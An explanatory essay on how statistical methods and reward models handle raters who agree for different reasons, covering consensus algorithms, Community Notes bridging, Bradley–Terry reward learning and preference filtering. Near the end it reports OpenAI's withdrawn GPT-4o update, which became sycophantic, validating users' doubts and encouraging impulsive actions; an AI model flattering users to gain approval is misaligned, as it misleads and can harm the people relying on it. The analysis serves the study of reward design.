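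A better test is to change one possible reason and see whether the answer changes. If Ruth says she chose A for its plot, the publisher can show her a version with the same plot and clumsier prose. If Daniel judges by what sells, he should change his mind when he learns that stories like A have stopped selling. The agent's commission is harder to remove. The publisher could wait until the agent no longer represents the author of A and ask her again. If she now prefers B, the commission was probably the reason, unless she and the author parted on bad terms.

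## Can an algorithm tell a shared preference from a shared interest?

Sometimes the publisher can't run another study, the raters have left, and the only record is a table of who chose what, without their reasons. Statisticians have several ways to estimate from such a table which raters to trust and which answers are right. These methods all start from how often raters agree, so they can easily overrate the judgement of raters who agree because of a shared interest.

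### Raters who vouch for one another

The publisher doesn't know which story in each pair readers prefer or how accurate each rater is. Knowing which stories readers prefer would let it work out each rater's accuracy, and knowing each rater's accuracy would let it weight the votes and estimate which stories readers prefer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with the same problem in patients' medical records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable.

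Their method can start from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It compares each rater with those answers to estimate the rater's accuracy, then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The reasoning is sound if raters make mistakes independently, because the truth is then the only thing that could make them agree more often than chance.

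In this constructed example, five raters judge 100 pairs of stories. Each pair contains one story by a client of the same literary agency, and readers prefer the client's story in 50 of the pairs. Three of the raters earn a commission from the agency and choose its client's story 95 per cent of the time, whatever readers prefer. The other two judge by taste and choose the readers' favourite 80 per cent of the time. On average, the loop produces these estimates:

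| | Real accuracy | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater on commission | 50% | 94% | 95% |
| Each honest rater | 80% | 55% | 50% |

The three raters on commission usually form a majority, so the algorithm's first guess at the answers is mostly a list of the agency's clients. Compared with that list, the raters on commission look excellent and the honest raters look little better than chance. In the next round, the vote of a rater on commission counts about 14 times as much as an honest rater's, and the honest raters lose the little influence they had.

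The final answers pick the readers' favourite in only 50 of the 100 pairs. A majority vote would have picked it in about 54, and either honest rater alone in about 80. More pairs wouldn't help, because the loop would make the same mistake with higher confidence.

If two of the five raters had been on commission instead of three, the same loop would have correctly settled on 80 per cent for the honest raters and 50 per cent for the other two. The publisher could not tell which situation it was in.

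Some newer methods, such as the one in *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), save money by predicting which planned ratings will disagree with the majority and cancelling them. In simulations on two sets of images, this method cut more than 35 per cent of repeated ratings and kept over 99.9 per cent of the majority's labels. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a dissenting answer may contain useful information, but assume that workers are right more often than not. That is reasonable when the question is whether an object in a photograph is a pedestrian. On the publisher's panel, however, honest raters disagree with the majority in about 45 pairs out of 100 and raters on commission in about 6, so the publisher would mostly be cancelling honest work. Because the majority's labels would hardly change, the saving would seem to have no drawback.

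Munir and colleagues object to such methods more generally. They describe a "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which a statistical model treats people with a different point of view as faulty instruments. The problem is worse in the publisher's example, because the raters whom the loop marks as faulty are the only ones answering the question.

In the table of ratings, the two honest raters agree on 68 per cent of the pairs. If they were really no better than chance, they would agree on about half, so they must have something in common that the loop has not detected.

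### Counting the answer keys

A method from anthropology looks for this kind of leftover agreement. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) wrote *Culture as Consensus* for fieldworkers who know neither the right answers to their questions nor how much each informant knows. Their cultural consensus theory assumes that everyone has the same answer key, that they answer independently, and that each person has a fixed competence *D*, the probability of knowing any given answer. Someone who doesn't know guesses among the *L* options.

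Two raters match if both know the answer. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/*L*. So:

probability of a match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Rearranging this gives the product of their competences from the share of questions on which they match:

D₁D₂ = (L × share of matches − 1) / (L − 1)

The agreement between two raters gives only the product of their competences, but three pairs are enough to find each person's competence. Suppose three raters choose between two options. The first and second match 77 per cent of the time, the first and third 72.5 per cent, and the second and third 65 per cent. The products are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives 0.81, which is the square of the first rater's competence, so her competence is 0.9. The second rater's is 0.6 and the third's is 0.5. With more raters, factor analysis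 finds the competences that best fit all the pairs.

Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competences estimated only from matches between the students' answers correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from their real scores. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one, which said that the star of *Spartacus* was Burton. Most students thought this was true, but the star was Kirk Douglas. They had no stake in the answer, but a mistake that most people share is enough to make the method give a wrong answer.

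The theory includes a check on its assumption of a single answer key: if the assumption holds, one pattern should explain nearly all the agreement between raters. Researchers use each pattern's eigenvalue, calculated from the table of corrected matches, to measure how much it explains. Romney and colleagues want the first eigenvalue to be "several times" the second, with every rater positively related to the first pattern. Researchers now commonly accept a ratio of about three to one. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

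The check can fail, as it did in Guatemala, where one of the researchers had asked townspeople about 27 diseases. When people said which diseases were contagious, the first pattern explained 69 per cent of the variance and the second 8 per cent. When they said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent, and many people were negatively related to the first pattern. These informants evidently didn't share the hot-cold distinction, though anthropologists had often treated it as a shared belief.

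The publisher's five raters come much closer to passing. Two raters on commission match 90.5 per cent of the time, which gives a product of 0.81. The two honest raters match 68 per cent of the time, which gives 0.36. A rater on commission and an honest one match half the time, which gives zero. When the table includes each rater's competence squared, the first eigenvalue is 2.43 and the second is 0.72, a ratio of 3.4. The three-to-one rule therefore implies that the panel has one answer key and that the raters on commission know it very well.

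A careful researcher might still notice that the honest raters have no relation to the first pattern, when under the theory every rater's should be positive. But if all five raters were on commission, that clue would disappear. The first eigenvalue would be 4.05, the second would be zero, and the data would fit the theory perfectly. When three such raters agree on a pair, the odds under the theory are 6,859 to 1 that they are right. Their agreement would be reliable evidence about the agency's client list, but no better than a coin toss as evidence about readers.

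A dominant pattern therefore shows that raters share one answer key, but not which question the key answers. Romney and colleagues say that their model is for shared beliefs and that "preference" data need other kinds of models. The publisher could get closer to a shared belief by asking which story most readers would prefer, but raters on commission could still name the client's story.

Later versions of the theory allow more than one answer key. In 2012, Royce Anders and William Batchelder published a model that sorts raters into groups while estimating a separate key for each group. Given enough pairs, such a model could separate the three raters on commission from the two honest ones. This would improve on Dawid and Skene's loop because the publisher would see two lists of winners instead of one. The publisher would still have to decide which list to believe, and more raters would support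 the agency's list.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm when they worked at Twitter, as X was then called. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The algorithm predicts each rating as:

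overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates in general. The two factors measure which side the rater and the note are on. The predicted rating goes up when the factors have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the algorithm accounts for generosity and sides, and X used it as the note's score. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if its intercept was at least 0.40.

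The algorithm infers which side a rater is on from the ratings alone. It finds the intercepts and factors that predict the ratings best, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of an intercept but only 0.03 times the square of a factor, so the algorithm attributes approval to sides wherever the ratings allow.

For a toy comparison, suppose earlier ratings have put raters on two sides, with factors of 1 and −1. The overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the penalties apply once per rating.

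| Who rated the note | Approving | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from one side | 8 of 8 | 0.13 | No |
| Four from each side | 6 of 8 (3 from each side) | 0.48 | Yes |
| Four from each side | 8 of 8 | 0.70 | Yes |

The one-sided note has the higher approval rate, but all eight of its raters are on the same side, so their ratings can't show whether the note is good or just appeals to that side. The algorithm divides the approval between the intercept and the factor, and because it penalizes the intercept five times as heavily, it attributes only a sixth of the approval to the intercept. The note with mixed approval was equally popular on both sides, so the algorithm attributes all of its approval to the intercept, apart from a small reduction for the penalty.

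Requiring support from both sides is a stricter test than a shared preference. If eight raters on one side approve of a note and two on the other side reject it, the note has 80 per cent approval, but its intercept is only about 0.25, so X would not show it. A platform may have good reasons to demand support from both sides before labelling somebody's post, but a publisher who only wants to know what most readers like has no such reason.

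Bridging works best when the two sides have opposed stakes. If half the raters earned a commission from one agency and half from a rival, the ratings would probably divide mainly by agency, and the factors would capture that division. A high intercept would then mean that some raters had praised a story against their own interest, as the agent for the author of B did when she chose A.

### How well does bridging work?

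In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who had not rated them. People who saw notes chosen by this type of algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen only because they had at least 84 per cent approval reduced agreement by 22 per cent. Republicans and Democrats also both found the algorithm's notes more helpful than notes chosen in simpler ways, by about ten and three percentage points respectively.

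The researchers used that survey to choose their algorithm, so the figure of 41 per cent may overstate the algorithm's effect. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction was about 26 per cent, although the notes in it had met a lower threshold. Both surveys support the claim that bridging finds notes with broad appeal, but neither examined whether the people who rated the notes had a stake in them.

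In September 2022, the platform gave raters a new motive. Contributors now had to earn the right to write notes, partly by giving ratings that matched each note's eventual status. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the published algorithm on ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted from their side fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

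Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people in the minority began to rate strategically, as Owen did for his bonus. The timing supports this, as does the larger shift among established raters than among newcomers. But Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, and many users had other reasons to behave differently. A weaker link between sides and ratings could also mean that people had become more fair-minded, which was the programme's aim. The ratings alone can't distinguish someone who has stopped being partisan from someone who has learned to hide it.

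The original algorithm already contained a similar filter. It scored all the notes once, removed raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66 per cent of the provisional results, and then scored the notes again. This filter and a similar test for people who had written notes together removed about half the raters. The filter is a cruder version of Dawid and Skene's loop and could remove honest dissenters in the same way.

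Researchers disagree about what should replace it. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose answers are predictable after accounting for their side and generosity, even if they often oppose the majority. This improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, warn that any model that equates consistency with quality will treat predictable partisans as reliable. They instead weight raters by an estimate of how closely their ratings follow the quality of notes after removing the effect of sides.

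On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, Goyal and colleagues' version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on notes that attracted many ratings. It also held up better against simulated attacks. There is no independent record of how good the notes are, so they have to judge the method on real data by its internal consistency. Their measure of quality comes from all the ratings together, so if many raters on both sides had the same stake, the method would probably give those raters more weight and raters without the stake less.

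Slowness is the most common complaint about Community Notes. Most notes never reach the threshold, and many that do arrive late. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50 per cent fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer if it took about 48 hours. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, this criticism led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025. The delay also makes a missing note harder to interpret, because raters may have disagreed about it or too few people on one side may have seen it.

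Requiring approval from both sides also lets one side block a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its owner's posts as unhelpful. The note had gained "helpful" status about three hours after the post and lost it about a day later. The appeal may not have been the cause, but the toy model shows how it could have been. If a note has four approvals from each side and eight more people on one side then reject it, its intercept falls from 0.70 to 0.38, just below the threshold.

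New raters create a different weakness. Goyal and colleagues point out that the algorithm treats raters as neutral until it has enough ratings to place them, and that neutral raters have the most influence on a note's score. In the toy model, eight approvals from raters with a factor of zero give an intercept of 0.70, the same as unanimous approval from both sides. The 2022 version ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings, so a group with a stake in a note would first have had to rate other notes without favouring either side.

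### A stake on both sides

These weaknesses all follow from how the algorithm defines a side. Meta's *Facebook Community Notes*, which describes a similar programme, says that the system looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, and that it uses only their rating history. That history shows whom contributors have disagreed with before, but not what they own, who pays them or what they stand to gain this time.

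Suppose a note defends a company, and all eight people who rate it hold shares in that company. Four are on the left and four on the right. They have disagreed about hundreds of notes on immigration and taxes, so the algorithm gives their agreement a lot of weight and assigns the note an intercept of 0.70. But their political differences have nothing to do with why they approved the note.

If only some of the raters held shares, an algorithm with a second factor might detect the difference between shareholders and everyone else, provided the two groups disagreed on enough notes. Goyal and colleagues caution that a typical rater scores fewer than 1 per cent of all notes, so extra factors may fit noise. If everyone who rated such notes held shares, the algorithm would have no difference to detect.

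Suppose a note's intercept is the sum of the value that raters see in it and the gain that they all expect from it. The ratings determine only this sum, so no refinement of the model could separate the two. A note with 0.5 of value and no gain would receive the same ratings, on average, as one with 0.1 of value and 0.4 of gain.

The same is true of the publisher's five raters. Suppose another publisher also has five raters and 100 pairs of stories, but the three raters who agree closely are honest. They know their readers well and choose the readers' favourite 95 per cent of the time. The other two earn a small commission from the agency and choose its client's story 80 per cent of the time. As before, readers prefer the client's story in half the pairs.

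The two panels are equally likely to produce any given table of ratings. In both, three raters match one another 90.5 per cent of the time, the other two match 68 per cent of the time, and members of different groups match half the time. A method that uses only the table must therefore give both publishers the same answer. If it leads the second publisher to trust the group of three, which would be right, it will lead the first to do the same.

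With enough ratings, an algorithm can often find that a panel contains two groups, estimate how closely each group agrees, and list the stories each one favours. It can't determine which group judged by taste, or whether a group that agrees about everything has a stake in common. To settle that, a publisher needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a study that varied the commissions. In this case, the agency's client list would be enough.

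## What does an AI system learn from raters who agree for different reasons?

A publisher that keeps a table of its ratings can at least look up who chose what. Developers usually train a reward model on the texts and choices without the raters' identities or reasons, so the model combines Ruth's taste, Daniel's sales forecast and Owen's guess into a single score for each output.

### From choices to a score

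The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score *u* and assumes that a rater who compares *a* with *b* will choose *a* with this probability:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

This is the formula from the example of rested and strained raters, so only the difference between the scores matters. An output wins about 73 per cent of the time when it is one point ahead and about 88 per cent when it is two points ahead. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

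The formula gives two outputs similar scores when raters disagree about which is better. If 60 per cent of raters choose A over B, A scores about 0.4 points higher, whether every rater is unsure which story is better or two groups firmly disagree.

### How a second choice can win

In this constructed example, a publisher shows a large panel every pair of stories from a set of three. Sixty per cent of the raters judge by taste and rank the stories A, B, C. The other 40 per cent judge by what will sell and rank them B, C, A.

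| Comparison | Raters who choose the first story | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each story's win rates add up to 1.2 for A (0.6 + 0.6), 1.4 for B (0.4 + 1.0) and 0.4 for C (0.4 + 0). The best-fitting scores put the stories in the same order, with B at 1.55, A at 1.24 and C at 0. The reward model therefore predicts that most raters will choose B over A, although 60 per cent of them chose A.

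B wins because both groups prefer it to C. One group enjoyed B more, and the other expects it to sell better. The panel is unanimous only in preferring B to C, yet that preference decides whether A or B wins. If the publisher had left C out, A would have won.

If the 40 per cent were readers with a different taste, B would be a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last. But they were forecasting sales, so B is the wrong answer for a publisher who wants to know what readers enjoy. Their forecasts outweighed the choices of the raters who answered the publisher's question. The choices and the resulting reward model would be the same in both cases.

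*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. In the paper, "hidden context" means anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, mood or understanding of the question. A rater's motive is hidden context. When motives vary, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater will prefer an output to another candidate.

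The proof depends on the fact that, at the best fit, each output's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, even if the predictions for particular pairs are badly wrong. For story A in the table, 0.42 + 0.78 is 1.2, the same total as 0.6 + 0.6. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the totals. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual totals to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

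### When the theorem applies

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each output any score, with a mild penalty on large scores. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues restate the theorem for a single prompt and let some candidates appear more often than others. In the publisher's example, B beats A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. Adding three paraphrases of A that raters like as much as the original would lower C's share enough to put A ahead, even though the raters' preferences stayed the same.

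Language models often produce near-duplicates, so a reward model can depend on how many versions of an answer happened to be in the sample. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to outputs that resemble many others, but the developer must first decide which outputs count as similar.

The result also changes if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, as many well-known projects do. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. Story A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. This ranking suits the publisher only because most of the panel judged by taste. If the sales forecasters had been in the majority, B would have won under either method.

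Real reward models also use one set of parameters to score every output, so they can't score each output independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make a model reverse a unanimous preference, scoring *b* above *a* when every rater chose *a*. This happens when the parameters that best fit the other comparisons get that pair wrong. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

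Different motives don't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the model normally ranks outputs by their average value to raters if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and equally large for every output. Distortion comes from motives that favour particular outputs, as a sales forecast favours B and C over A.

A better formula can't recover average value from choices alone either. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the few who need it. Raters' choices record which answer they prefer but not how much they care, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out. The paper proves that no method that uses only such choices can always avoid this kind of mistake.

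Later training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often a model produces each output. In the idealised version of RLHF that the survey describes, the final probability of an output is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β controls how strongly the developer optimises. Suppose a language model initially produces stories like A, B and C equally often. With β at 1, it produces B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With β at 5, it produces B 82 per cent of the time and A 18 per cent.

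### Two questions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which the hidden context was known. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves receives no information about which criterion a rater used.

The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other complied with the prompt. For harmless prompts, the researchers also measured how often each model picked the answer that raters had found more helpful.

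| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The single model trained on both sets of ratings did worse than each specialised model at that model's own task. A harmful answer could get the higher score because it was so helpful.

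Their remedy, in the last row, is distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. The range should be wide when two groups of ratings pull an output's score in opposite directions. A cautious developer can then rank outputs by the low end of the range. Suppose a safe answer has an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while a harmful one has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The harmful answer has the higher average, but the lowest 1 per cent of its range lies below −4.2, compared with below −2.3 for the safe answer, so the cautious ranking puts the safe answer first.

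All of the improvement came from ranking the answers cautiously. When the same model ranked them by average score, it put the harmful answer first 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary reward model did. The cautious version also lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers tested only which answers the reward models ranked higher, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave. The language models of 2023 are long out of date, but the problem of combining two questions in one score doesn't depend on their quality.

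The method did detect that the questions had been mixed. It estimates how much of the variation in scores the text itself explains. In one version, that share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness ratings, 77 per cent for the harmlessness ratings and only 53 per cent for the two sets combined.

### Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree

A simpler way to handle disagreement is to discard items with high disagreement or give them less weight, which Ghafouri and colleagues report developers commonly do. A related filter uses the strength of a single rater's preference. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers left out comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference, then treated all the others as equally strong.

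Most disagreements between raters may not be mistakes, but some are, which is the case for filtering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept a pair when reward models agreed with its label, and human checkers agreed with 86 per cent of the labels it kept, compared with 69 per cent when an older reward model did the filtering alone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. Three of the researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs to work out why the raters had disagreed. Length was a factor in 38 and 44 per cent of the disputes, and an ambiguous request in about a fifth. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14 and 24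 per cent.

These explanations come from the researchers, since nobody asked the raters, and the researchers agreed only moderately among themselves (kappa was just under 0.6). Even so, a developer who deletes disputed pairs will probably lose a lot of information about tastes in length and format. The public version of one dataset was already missing its most disputed pairs, which left about 10,000 of 12,000.

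An ordinary reward model doesn't learn to recognise disputed pairs just because they are left in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the average difference was 1.34 points. A language model trained on such scores would be rewarded almost as much for siding with one camp in a dispute as for following a consensus.

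*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers trained chatbot characters for social conversation, describes a direct test of whether filtering produces a better reward model. Three raters judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. The developers trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on every individual answer, or on one randomly chosen answer per pair.

| Training data | Accuracy on unanimous pairs, first type of model | Accuracy on unanimous pairs, second type |
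|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| Every answer | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random answer per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The choice of training data made a difference of less than one percentage point. Random single answers would have been much cheaper, since unanimous pairs need three ratings each and raters disagree on many pairs. Filtering was more useful for testing. When the developers tested against one random answer per pair, the first type of model scored about 59 per cent before training and between 59 and 60 per cent afterwards, so the improvement was almost invisible. The developers caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

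*Users as Annotators* (2025) filtered out inattentive users and found that the best filtering threshold varied by setting and that a strict one could leave too little training data.

Filtering for unanimous agreement also strengthens whichever motive is most common. In the example with three stories, three randomly chosen raters agree about A and B only 28 per cent of the time. When they do agree, they choose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for individual raters. A reward model trained on the unanimous pairs would rank A first, which is what readers want. If 60 per cent of the panel had been forecasting sales, the same filter would have strengthened their forecast instead.

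The result is worse when motives vary from one panel to another. Suppose the publisher sends half of its story pairs to panels of three raters who judge by taste, each choosing the readers' favourite with probability 0.8. It sends the other half to panels of three raters who earn a commission on one of the two stories, each choosing that story with probability 0.95. Readers prefer the commissioned story half the time.

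| | Taste panels | Commission panels | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per pair: correct | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Majority of three: correct | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Unanimous pairs only: correct | 98% | 50% | 68% |
| Share of pairs that are unanimous | 52% | 86% | 69% |

The filter works very well on the taste panels. But it deletes nearly half of their pairs and keeps most of the commission panels' pairs, so the commission panels supply 62 per cent of the remaining data instead of half. The publisher would have done slightly better with a majority vote on every pair.

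The same limit applies to the test of engaging replies. Every rater had the same goal, so agreement could show that a reply was engaging, but not that it was accurate or good for the reader. The filter also fails to remove spurious unanimity. It would keep both Helen and Marcus in the data because they agree about the kidnapping chapter, although one thinks it is true and the other thinks it is invented.

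Filtered pairs may still be the right ones for comparing finished systems. Developers often use a language model as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of disputed pairs, about as often as when raters agreed. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request, the judge usually favoured the answer that complied. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving disputed pairs out of general tests, because including them lowers the scores of developers who choose a cautious policy. Developers would then need a separate test of how their systems handle disputes.

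### What the thumbs-up rewarded

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the model had become too flattering and agreeable because the update focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

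OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A user might press thumbs-up because an answer solved a problem, was pleasant to read or took their side in a quarrel, and the button records all three identically. A system trained to get more thumbs-up clicks can do so by being more useful or more agreeable.

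The company believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests of capability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users also seemed to show that they liked the new model. Some of the expert testers who talked to it said that it felt slightly off, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it released the update.

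The trial was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed. OpenAI measures such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward agreeable answers, that habit will influence both the training signal and the trial. The two will then agree even if the model has become worse, so the trial does little to confirm the training signal. The testers were more independent because they judged the model by other standards, including OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour.

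The case fits the general point about agreement but can't prove it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the ratings nor an experiment that removed only the new signal. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes made the problem worse. No published evidence shows how many users clicked for each reason, so the claim that their motives differed is still an inference, though a very plausible one.

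Users may even have shared a preference for the flattering answers when they clicked. But they rated one answer at a time, which is different from judging what kind of assistant they would want for a year. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would bring the feedback closer to that judgment, but flattery could also keep someone satisfied for a year.

### Separate scores for separate questions

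The 2023 experiment suggests a simple remedy, which is to train a separate reward model for each question if the developer knows which one each rater answered. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher only 3.7 per cent of the time, and the helpfulness model was the most accurate on helpfulness. The developer must still combine the scores, and this can go wrong. OpenAI already had several signals before its GPT-4o update and appears to have upset the balance between them.

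Comparing reward models trained on different groups' conversations can also warn developers of a problem. *CharacterFlywheel* describes two such models, one trained on conversations by internal users and testers and the other on conversations by the public. For the twelfth version of the chatbot, the model trained on public conversations preferred the new version in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, while the other preferred it in only 43.7 per cent. In a live trial, average engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The developers now treat a wide gap between the two models as a warning sign and try to keep both figures below 65 per cent. They based this rule largely on one failure, so its reliability is uncertain.

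When nobody recorded the question, the developer can try to separate the raters instead. Halpern and colleagues describe proposals that sort people into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their answers, and train a reward model for each group. In the publisher's example, one model would rank the stories A, B, C and the other B, C, A. Another proposal is to skip the sorting and look for a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split. Their survey doesn't report tests of how well these methods work.

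Such methods need a record of who gave each rating. If each rater makes only one comparison, raters who are indifferent between two answers produce the same data as raters who are evenly split between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mixture of preferences. A developer could therefore learn more from the same number of ratings by collecting at least two from each person and keeping them linked. The developer would still have to find out which group was judging by taste.

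### A range in place of a score

Later evidence on reward distributions is less encouraging than the experiment that introduced them. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the 2023 method on their two datasets, and it predicted individual raters' choices correctly only 53 and 57 per cent of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority's answers was correct 66 and 68 per cent of the time.

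They also measured how often each model rated a random disputed pair as more contentious than a random agreed pair. The 2023 method scored 0.55 and 0.57. The ordinary model scored 0.46 and 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Their own version also learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences, and it accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar answers alike. It matched the ordinary model's accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at detecting disputes. A third design, which predicts how many raters would give an answer each mark from one to five, scored 0.65 on the dataset with such marks. A developer could use these models to find pairs worth reviewing, but the models would miss many disputes.

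A range of scores also reflects only the disagreement that raters express. If every rater had earned a commission on story A, it would get a high score with a narrow range, so even a cautious ranking would favour it.

### Splitting the rating itself

Coyne recommends that, before collecting ratings, developers split each rating into separate dimensions and decide for each one whether raters are extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence or exercising authority. That decision determines who should rate, how to word the question and how to combine the answers.

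The developer of a medical chatbot might ask doctors whether an answer is factually correct and accept the majority's answer. It might ask a random sample of the public whether the answer is offensive and train on the percentage who say yes. It could leave the house style to a few employees who know what the designers like, and let a representative panel decide how much bluntness to accept for the sake of clarity.

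Raters can learn which role they have from the wording of the question. Coyne points out that "Which best fits company policy?" invites raters to stand in for the designers, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about others. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all invites them to decide.

His recommendation rests on an argument about what ratings are for, not on a trial of such a system. Rating each dimension separately is also slower and more expensive, and raters may let their overall impression affect every dimension. But in the three-story example, asking about enjoyment and sales separately would keep the forecasts out of the ratings of taste, though it still wouldn't expose an agent on commission.
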